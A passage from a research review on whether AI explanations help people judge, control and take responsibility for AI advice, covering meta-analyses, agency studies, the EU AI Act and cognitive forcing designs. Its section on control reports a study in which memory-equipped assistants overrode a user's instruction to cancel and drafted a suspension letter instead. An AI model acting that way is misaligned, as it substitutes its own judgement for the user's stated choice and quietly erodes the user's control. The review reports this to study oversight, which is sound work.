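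The small effect of explanations does not depend on any single study, since it stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever one Haag removed. But its interval only just excludes zero, and may be too narrow because many of the 68 comparisons share a study, a task and an AI with others. Haag divided each control group among its comparisons to avoid counting people twice, but otherwise seems to have treated the comparisons as independent.

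### Risk of bias

A study is at risk of bias if its design or reporting could have pushed the result in one direction. Haag rated the 33 studies with a standard checklist for randomised trials and judged 17 to be at low risk, 12 to raise some concerns and four to be at high risk. In many papers, the researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or did not check that the groups were alike at the start. Some researchers excluded participants after assigning them, and some published no analysis plan in advance.

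| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The weaker studies found larger gains, and the difference between the three groups was significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). By the same rough conversion, the benefit of an explanation in the low-risk studies was half a percentage point.

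Only four studies were at high risk, so this pattern could be largely due to something else they had in common. The pattern also did not appear in the comparison with no AI, where the low-risk studies found larger gains (0.62 against 0.37), although that difference could be due to chance. Haag also leniently rated a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan, because such plans are uncommon in the field.

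### Types of explanation

Compared with unexplained advice, feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.49). The three types may still differ in usefulness, because the intervals for past cases and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a gain or loss of a point or two. Haag suggests that the type matters less than whether the explanation suits the task, as cognitive fit theory would predict. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

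A more serious limitation is that Haag included only these three types. The pool leaves out written rationales from language models, which are now perhaps the most common explanations. It therefore doesn't include the large gain from ChatGPT-5's rationales on logic questions or the lack of any gain on visual puzzles.

### An earlier synthesis

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), some of whom later ran the hotel-review experiment on appropriate reliance, pooled nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found an effect of 0.59 for explained advice compared with no AI, and 0.07 compared with unexplained advice (interval −0.15 to 0.30). Haag's averages are almost the same, but the smaller one is statistically significant, mainly because Haag had more data.

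The two meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In the earlier one, two articles supplied 23 of the 33 comparisons against working without AI. One of those articles was by Bansal and colleagues, who showed some participants the AI's advice with a confidence score. Schemmer's team counted the score as an explanation and Haag did not, so the same participants count as receiving explained advice in one meta-analysis and unexplained advice in the other.

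The 2022 meta-analysis also found that explained advice helped people much more with text (0.72) than with tables of data (0.01). However, it compared explained advice with no AI help, so the difference may only show that the advice itself, rather than the explanations, was more useful for text. Seven of the eight results for tables came from predicting what criminal defendants would do, which neither people nor AI can do well.

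### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the accuracy or quality of work by people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity. They also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be too high, but found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

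The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, as in 249 of the 370 results, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks and set the AI's accuracy at 73 percent in each.

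| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

Average complementarity was almost the same with explanations (−0.25) as without them (−0.21). Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should perhaps pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it mostly compares different experiments with different tasks and AIs. If the experiments with explanations used harder tasks, the averages could be similar even if the explanations helped.

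A reanalysis of the same studies suggests that explanations may need to be paired with feedback to be effective. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether participants were told the right answer after each decision. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the teams tended to do better (0.30), although the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

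This makes sense if people have to learn from experience which explanations accompany mistakes. Bansal and colleagues gave a similar reason for their result with book reviews. However, only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments varied the feedback. Experimenters who gave feedback may also have chosen more suitable tasks. The effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues controlled for the factors in the original meta-analysis one at a time. But feedback teaches people much less when it is late or unreliable, and a doctor may learn the right diagnosis only weeks later or never.

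### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that they improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. The 2022 meta-analysis includes two experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues in which an AI explained its predictions with short decision rules. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, adding the rules lowered their accuracy from 63.9 to 60.0 percent. When they predicted people's incomes, the rules raised accuracy from 70 to 73 percent. The average change is a loss of about half a point, although accuracy changed by at least three points in each task.

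Each experiment had only 50 people per group, and the gain on incomes could be due to chance. But chance would not easily explain the difference between the two effects (−0.55 and 0.28). From all 11 comparisons, Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect of explanations in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. A designer therefore learns little about a particular system from the average.

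Haag's larger pool is more consistent. Removing the five most unusual of the 68 results left the average at 0.10 and cut the share of variation not due to chance from 50 to 15 percent. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may be the cases where explanations mattered most. Still, most of the results fit a small, roughly constant effect, so differences between tasks probably don't fully explain the low average.

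Effects can also partly cancel out within a single experiment if explanations make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, as they did for the medical students and for the participants in Marusich and colleagues' study. This does not show up in a meta-analysis of accuracy, because each study contributes only its net effect, and the studies then appear to agree.

The net effect depends on how often the AI is right, as in the prescribing experiment, so an average near zero may partly reflect the accuracy experimenters chose for their AI. A meta-analysis could test this only by pooling responses to right and wrong advice separately, and many papers don't report enough detail for that.

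### How well the experiments represent current use

Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a few fixed options. Haag considered only such tasks, and in Vaccaro's pool 336 of the 370 results come from decisions and only 34 from creating something, such as a text or an image. Compared with the better of the two working alone, people and AI together did significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions. An emergency doctor does some of both, thinking of possible diagnoses and then choosing between them.

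The AI in these experiments is also weak by current standards. Vaccaro's search ended in June 2023, and 65 of the results come from a simulated AI and 107 from simple statistical models. Many experimenters used an AI about as accurate as people, or planted mistakes, because they needed wrong advice to study how people respond to it. Current models make far fewer mistakes on many of the same tasks, and an experiment with an AI that is wrong a third of the time cannot show how people respond when mistakes are rare.

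The pooled results provide almost no evidence about time pressure. Few of the experiments set a deadline, and neither Haag nor Vaccaro and colleagues examined whether time limits affected the results. Haag's measure, accuracy, also leaves out how long people took, so an explanation that added a point of accuracy but doubled the time would count as a success. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that earlier reviews linked time pressure and heavy workloads to overreliance, but those reviews mostly covered older kinds of automation.

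Participants usually have enough time, but the tasks are too repetitive. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical experiment in Vaccaro's pool was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. People who grow tired or bored may simply start accepting the advice, so the experiments themselves may cause some of the overreliance they measure.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people, who matched 50 short biographies to professions with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. About half of each group saw highlighted words. The AI was wrong about exactly one biography in every set of five, so the researchers could follow overreliance over time.

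Among people who worked in a single session, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47 percent in the first set to 60 percent in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice could explain why they got faster, but not why they accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

Short sessions did not solve the problem, since overreliance also rose among people who had them with explanations. It fell slightly among those who had them without explanations, but each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, so these differences are unreliable. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome. Zhang and colleagues point out that people might come to trust an AI more over time however researchers arrange the work. If so, the rise would be a problem with AI advice rather than with the design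 of the experiments.

Fatigue affects people with and without explanations, so it need not distort the comparison between them. But if people read explanations at first and later ignored them, an average over 50 decisions would understate the effect of an explanation on someone who reads it. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this in how often people agreed with the AI, but their experiment was too small to rule it out. Some real work, such as a radiologist's day of reading scans, is as repetitive as working through 50 biographies, though an ambulance crew's work is less so.

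*Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of research on reliance, argues that the field has largely neglected realistic decisions. Pooling cannot correct this, because more experiments of the same kind make the average more precise but no more applicable to a busy hospital. Haag's 0.09 is a fairly good estimate of what older kinds of explanation add when people classify things without time pressure, with an AI that is often wrong. For a rushed doctor reading a current model's rationale, the few experiments close to that situation are a better guide, even though each gives a much less precise estimate.

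## Studies of whether people feel, and are, in control

Organisations keep a person in charge of a decision partly for accuracy, but also so that someone can stop a bad recommendation and answer for the result. The pooled accuracy results do not show whether people had the power to stop one, or felt that they did.

People can feel more or less in control than they are. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review an experiment in which players steered a dot that responded after a delay. The computer either carried out every command or ignored the wrong ones. Players felt more in control when it ignored the wrong ones, although they had less control. In a similar experiment, this happened even when the researchers had told players about the help beforehand. The review also cites experiments in which the presence of another person or a robot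 weakened people's sense of agency over events they fully controlled.

In a hospital, a doctor's sense of control could differ from their actual control in either direction. A doctor who reads the AI's fluent explanation, agrees with it and signs the prescription may feel fully in charge even if the AI in effect chose the drug. Another doctor may feel that the hospital's software makes the decisions but still be able to cancel any order it proposes.

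Feeling in control matters even when the feeling is inaccurate. According to Pagliari and colleagues, people watch events more closely when they feel in control of them, and drivers brake later in an emergency when cruise control is on. The researchers therefore see some value in an illusion of control that keeps an operator engaged, though they acknowledge that creating one raises ethical questions. Such an illusion could also stop a doctor from noticing how little they were deciding.

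### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists distinguish a judgement of agency from a feeling of agency. The judgement is what people conclude when they think back on an event. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, such as the six questions used in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots. These ratings partly measure success. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which people who performed better also reported more agency, even when they knew that something else was largely responsible. An explanation that made people more accurate could therefore raise their ratings without giving them more control.

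The feeling of agency is the immediate impression of having done something, and people are often unaware of it. Researchers usually infer it from intentional binding, which Haggard and colleagues first reported in 2002. When people deliberately cause an effect, the action and the effect seem closer together in time than they were. If someone presses a key, hears a beep 500 milliseconds later and estimates the gap at 450, the 50-millisecond underestimate is a sign of binding. When the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer than it was.

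Researchers can ask people to estimate the gap between their action and the beep, or to report where the hand of a fast clock was when they acted or heard the beep. The clock method shows whether the perceived time of the action or of the beep has shifted, but it takes longer and is hard to combine with a task that people have to watch.

Psychologists disagree about what binding measures. In 2012, Marc Buehner reported that people also perceive two events as closer together when the second has a mechanical cause. Binding may therefore reflect a belief about cause and effect more than a feeling of control. *Preserving Sense of Agency* also notes recent doubts about whether binding predicts anything about users' experience, and its researchers chose a questionnaire instead.

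Binding and questionnaires can also give opposite results. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, two people each pressed a button to start a tone. Both showed binding, but only the one who acted first claimed to have caused the tone. When a computer replaced one of the people, the remaining person showed no binding but claimed agency when told that they had caused the tone. A finding about "agency" from one measure may therefore not hold for the other.

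### Instructing a computer to act

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle used both measures in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026). Their first experiment had 35 people in the analysis. Participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the time between the key press and the beep but overestimated the time between the voice and the movement.

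The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, used a simple game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. Participants either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to let the computer choose at random. The voice responded directly to the key press, without a beep. Participants underestimated the gap before the voice by about 42 milliseconds and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement by about 31 milliseconds, although the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

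Choosing the direction made no detectable difference to binding, but it made a large difference to whether participants judged that they had caused the movement. They mostly said they had when they chose the direction, and mostly denied it when they pressed the space bar, whether they won or lost points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome of an instruction, but may still judge that they caused it.

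The conclusion about feeling is less secure than the one about judgement. The researchers adjusted the time estimates for the real length of each gap, and errors adjusted this way normally average about zero over a whole experiment, so if one gap seems too short, another has to seem too long. Binding was therefore stronger for the computer's reply than for the movement, but may still have occurred for the movement. The last gap also began with the computer's voice, so it did not directly measure the link between the person's own key press and the outcome.

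These participants gave instructions, whereas people with AI advice receive a recommendation. Still, the result on judgement suggests a difference between a doctor who types in a dose and one who clicks "accept". The doctor who types in a dose has made a specific choice, while the one who clicks is closer to the participant with the space bar, although the doctor sees the answer before accepting it.

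### How much help people receive

Most experiments on agency and automation vary how much the machine does, without having it explain its actions. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier study by Coyle and colleagues in which people kept their sense of agency when a computer gave them a little help. A lot of help lowered it, even when the help got them what they wanted.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) found much the same in an aircraft simulator. Participants had to steer an aircraft away from a conflict with another one. Without automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out, then learned whether it had worked. Across four levels, the researchers automated progressively more of these steps. As automation increased, binding weakened and people judged that they had less agency,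 so the two measures agreed here. Pagliari and colleagues cite a similar result from a driving simulator, where drivers felt less agency with assistance than without it.

Other experiments found that help increased the sense of agency, as in the game with the dot. In one, people used a joystick to follow a moving target while a computer made most of the corrections, which improved both their performance and their sense of agency. In another, people's sense of agency stayed high when a system helped them follow an ideal path but fell sharply when it pursued the goal for them. In a driving experiment, people's sense of agency stayed high when the automated driver shared their intention and the two drove well together.

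These results are compatible if the feeling of agency depends on both a good outcome and having something left to do. AI advice would then be a borderline case, because the person still makes the final choice but the AI does the part of the work that involves thinking. Pagliari and colleagues report that people also feel more agency when they choose among more alternatives, so a single recommendation might reduce the feeling more than a list would. Nobody seems to have tested this with medical advice.

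*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes ResQ, a system that turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions. The user answers them, GPT-4o drafts a reply, and the user can edit the draft before sending it. Twelve people tried ResQ in a controlled experiment and eight in a field study. Answering questions was faster and took less effort than writing instructions for a language model, and the replies were as good, but people felt less agency and less control over the text.

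ResQ users could add their own answers, ask for a new draft or rewrite the whole email, so they still decided what they sent. But the AI chose the questions, and with them the points the reply would cover. Users may therefore have been right to feel a loss of agency.

Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tested a tool for making images, stories and videos. Before generating anything, the tool shows what it has assumed about the user's request. Someone who asks for a cat hosting a party might see that the AI has added a patio, and could delete it. The tool also asks multiple-choice questions, with an option to let the AI decide.

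Eight people from the researchers' institution used the tool for half an hour. They then rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (increased), where 3 meant unchanged.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control | 3.89 |
| Ownership of the work | 3.22 |
| Willingness to claim authorship | 2.75 |

All eight participants in Wang and Pushkarna's study said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did, whereas ResQ's questions lowered agency. But the study had no comparison group, and participants compared the tool with others from memory, just after a demonstration by colleagues. One participant felt no ownership of the result because the tool had offered options at every step, and no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. That complaint could apply to ResQ too. The questions also serve different purposes. A question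 about an imaginary party may suggest new possibilities, while a question about a colleague's email mainly saves typing.

### Experiments that vary explanations

Far fewer experiments test whether explanations affect the sense of agency. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, by Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, reports two that used an aircraft supervision task. Messages told participants what the automated system was about to do. In one version, the word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark showed the direction the system had selected. The messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept the system. Pagliari and colleagues, one of whom worked on the study, report that the messages also increased people's sense of control.

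These messages described what the system would do, with almost no explanation of why. Knowing the next action may be enough for a sense of agency, which depends partly on being able to predict events, but it would not help a supervisor judge whether turning left was a good idea.

*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) varied both help and explanation. Participants steered around obstacles, with or without a free choice of direction, and in some conditions saw how confident the system was in the direction to take. When participants saw this confidence, they had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in their decisions and performed better. Taking away the choice of direction had similar benefits, contrary to what Berberian and colleagues found with automation.

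However, the benefit may have come from the advice. Pagliari and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which one system showed its relative confidence in each of two answers and the other showed nothing. Someone who sees 80 percent for left and 20 percent for right learns which answer the system recommends and how strongly. The experiment would then have compared explained advice with no advice, and that comparison also produces the largest gains in accuracy.

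| Study | What the researchers varied | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Amount of automation | Fell as automation increased |
| Didion and colleagues | Whether people chose the direction | Judgement rose with choice, binding did not change |
| Miura and colleagues | Answering questions or writing instructions | Lower with questions |
| Wang and Pushkarna | Nothing, since everyone used the same tool | Rated higher than with usual tools |
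| Le Goff and colleagues | Messages about the system's next action | Higher with messages |
| *Leveraging human agency* | Freedom to choose, and display of the system's confidence | Higher without the choice, and higher with the display |

Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations strengthen the sense of agency, which makes people accept the system. The last two studies in the table are consistent with this, but neither used written rationales or feature attribution. Acceptance is also a doubtful goal when the system is sometimes wrong. Pagliari and colleagues themselves warn that explanation can come close to manipulation, and that explanations should not lead operators to accept proposals without discussion.

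### Control over what happens

People have actual control only if they can notice that a recommendation is wrong, have the time and authority to change it, and can be sure that the change takes effect. An explanation can help only with noticing the error. For example, a nurse who can see exactly why a system ranked a patient as non-urgent has no control over the ranking if only the ward manager can change it.

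Giving people the final click also doesn't ensure that they are in control. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that remember earlier conversations and sometimes put what they have learned about a user ahead of the user's current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, the instruction was to cancel, but in one condition the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead. Three-quarters of the people who received this letter sent it. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

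Only 11 of the people who sent the suspension letter still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The assistant clearly thwarted what those 11 intended. The others may have come to prefer a suspension, so it is harder to say whether the assistant overrode their choice or changed their minds. If control were measured by who clicked "send", everyone in both groups would count as in control.

### Explanations people can act on

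Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, distinguish perceptual agency (the ability to see how a system works) from behavioural agency (the ability to influence it). Many social media platforms tell users why they are seeing a post, which gives them some perceptual agency, but users often have only a crude way to change the selection, such as switching personalisation off altogether.

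Wu and colleagues designed a mock version of TikTok, a video app, that combined explanations with user control. Users could set how much their searches, viewing habits, stated interests, friends and personal details should count in choosing videos, and a coloured icon on each video showed which of these had mattered most. Someone who gave more weight to viewing habits should then see more green icons, which would show them that the change had worked. Being able to change the settings would also give people a reason to look at the icons.

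In interviews, 19 participants said they wanted active influence over their recommendations. They were reacting to a mock-up, so we can learn from their answers what people would like to be able to do, but not whether such controls would change what they watch. The study was also about entertainment, where the right recommendation is largely the one the user prefers. A doctor who could lower the weight of a patient's age in a diagnostic system might feel more in control and make worse diagnoses.

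Most of the actions that doctors find useful are ones they take outside the AI. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what they would do with different kinds of information. The doctors imagined using an AI that recommended drug doses for a hospital patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined one that assigned students to courses of different levels. The researchers used the interviews to compile a catalogue linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions.

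Some actions took place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, asking for more information about the AI or messaging a colleague. Others took place outside it, such as calling the pharmacist or speaking to a student's parents. A doctor who learns that the AI did not consider how two drugs interact can call the pharmacist, but a list of the model's most influential inputs may not suggest any next step.

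The catalogue also lists changes of mind as actions. One doctor said that seeing the variables the model used would make them trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." The doctor's hesitation seems justified, because if trusting the AI more counts as an action, then an explanation that only persuades people is actionable. Under a stricter test, information would be actionable only if it could lead the user to do something that corrects a mistake. The interviews also recorded intentions, and doctors on a busy ward might not make the phone calls they described.

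A lending experiment provides some evidence from real decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with a researcher who varied whether loan evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation. When evaluators overrode the algorithm mainly where it seemed to contradict itself, the two together outperformed either alone. Evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Noticing a contradiction requires some view of the algorithm's reasoning, so this is the kind of control that explanations are supposed to provide.

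### Who seems responsible

A person who feels less responsible for a decision has less reason to check it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations make people feel less responsible and check less. In their 2025 experiment, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice. Of these participants, 102 also saw how much each feature of the car had counted towards the advice. The AI was 98 percent accurate in testing, but the researchers changed its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

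Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also assigned it more responsibility for the outcome and trusted its competence more, and both were associated with giving up right answers for wrong advice. When Matschak and colleagues controlled for trust and responsibility, participants who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. They conclude that transparency helps people spot bad advice but also makes them hand over responsibility, and that the harm was greater than the benefit.

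The experiment only partly supports this, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but merely measured transparency, trust and responsibility. The direct correlation between receiving explanations and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, which chance could easily produce with 200 people. Participants also answered the questions after all 12 cars, so following the AI several times might have led them to hold it responsible, rather than the other way round.

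The AI's advice was right half the time on a two-option task, which is no better than a coin toss, so people could gain nothing by relying on it. On average, they changed one right answer to a wrong one and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers. With a system that was right 95 percent of the time, handing over some responsibility might improve the decisions while leaving the person less able to answer for them.

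### Choosing not to see the reasons

People may also avoid reading an AI's explanations. In Chan's loan experiment, participants avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination when their own bonuses depended on repayment. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part, each considering pairs of unemployed borrowers who had asked for 10,000 dollars. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow its recommendation or override it and approve both loans.

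Participants had real power over the decision, and in many conditions they could also see the AI's reasons. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, people whose bonuses depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay.

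In this case, a person who doesn't know the reasons behind profitable advice can follow it without having to face them. An organisation that offers explanations but rewards staff only for results can expect some of the same behaviour. It would have a record that staff had access to the reasons, but borrowers would be no better protected.

Chan's second experiment shows what people miss when they skip an explanation. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

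That fact made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had grounds to reject the label if it was based on the gap, while the label might still be right if it was not. But the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers led them through the reasoning. The emergency doctor who has just heard about a patient's long flight is in the same position.

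### What European law requires

European law mostly concerns actual control. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. According to *Human supervision and decision-support* (2024), a paper from the French data protection authority, CNIL, such decisions are possible if the person consents, a contract requires them or a law explicitly allows them. CNIL also warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse.

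The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, sorting emergency calls and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that human overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
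- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as rejected applicants, a right to an explanation of the AI's role. This right does not extend to the employees who supervise the system.

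The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Organisations can check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

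The Act does not require a reason for every recommendation. A system could meet the duty on interpretation with good training and a clear display, and explanations could also help. The duty to remain aware of overreliance may be the hardest to fulfil, since warning people about anchoring did not change how far they adjusted in the replication that FORRT lists. An overseer who knows about overreliance and has a stop button can still accept a wrong answer because it looks right.

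### Do explanations support control?

The best argument for explanations is that people who see only an answer have no good way to overrule it. A reason gives them something to compare with what they know. The loan evaluators who caught contradictions had this kind of control. Chan's second experiment shows that a better recommendation alone cannot provide it, because sometimes only the person knows the fact that would correct the AI.

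But an explanation is also the AI's best way to change the person's mind. In the prescribing experiment, giving reasons lowered accuracy by about 14 points among students who had been right when the AI was wrong. Those students kept full authority over the answer, and many may have felt that they had thought it through. People also report more agency when things go well, whatever the cause, so explanations from an accurate system could make them feel in control even as their influence on the result shrank.

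There is a stronger case that explanations give people actual control than that they make people feel in control, but only under conditions that many systems do not meet. The explanation has to contain something that the person can check or knows better than the AI, and the person needs the time and authority to act on it. In an emergency, a brief statement of the AI's assumptions would meet these conditions more often than a long argument for its answer. The evidence on the sense of agency comes mainly from messages and confidence scores in simple steering tasks, so it may not apply to written rationales.

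One experiment could measure both whether doctors feel in control and whether they are. Researchers would give doctors the same advice with or without reasons, and some of the recommendations would be wrong. Half of the doctors could change an order themselves, while the other half could only send an objection to a colleague. The researchers would record how much control the doctors felt they had and how many wrong orders went through. If reasons made both groups feel more in control but neither group stopped more wrong orders, the reasons would have increased only the feeling of control.

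## Trials of explanations that adapt, and of alternatives to them

Many people don't use an AI's explanations to check its advice. Some designers have responded by making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Others have replaced the answer with evidence, or have adjusted explanations to the situation or to the mistake a person is likely to make.

### Making people think before they accept advice

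In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, and applied it to research on AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and how much each suggested replacement would reduce the carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so an attentive participant could notice that this ingredient was missing from the list.

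In one forcing design, participants had to click a button to see the advice and explanation. In another, they gave their own answer before seeing them, and in a third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The comparison designs showed the advice and explanation immediately. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
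|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter but hardly changed accuracy across all meals. Judging by the figures, people also followed right advice a little less often, about 67 percent of the time instead of 72. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice still widened, from about 8 percentage points to 19, so forcing made them better at telling the two apart as well as more suspicious. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

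The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to make people answer, wait or ask. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance.

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing by one measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of meals for which they found both the right ingredient to remove and its best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent. For everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove, so the difference in benefit between them may be modest.

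Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making the task harder, which would make an explanation more worth reading. But a 30-second wait doesn't make a meal harder to judge. It may instead remove the benefit of accepting the advice at once, since the person has to wait anyway. In an emergency department, that wait takes time from another patient's care. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such friction better than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems. The meal experiment can't confirm this, because its participants were crowd workers.

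Another way to make people think is to give them only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, at least on these tasks, where the explanations were good and people could check the answer.

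*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs in a diabetes meal-planning task with 108 people, 18 per design. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, then with the AI's answer, then with one of the designs added. According to both the abstract and the results section, showing the AI's confidence level improved accuracy. The abstract also reports a gain for text explanations, whereas the results section reports one for visual explanations and later reports that they had no effect. The later passage quotes a figure that belongs to the text explanations, so a labelling error probably caused the contradiction. Questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect did not significantly improve accuracy, but with 18 people per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

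Putting in effort before seeing an answer can make people check it less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing earbuds or finding a flat. Half of them first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. Each person received three responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

| | No questions | Questions first |
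|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more responses, both good and bad, and were no better at telling them apart. They accepted 60 percent of faulty responses when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43 percent when it was elsewhere. Being asked what they wanted probably made people feel understood, and they seem to have taken this as a sign that the assistant had also got the requirements right. A triage system that asks a nurse for details before making a recommendation could have the same effect.

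### Evidence for and against each option

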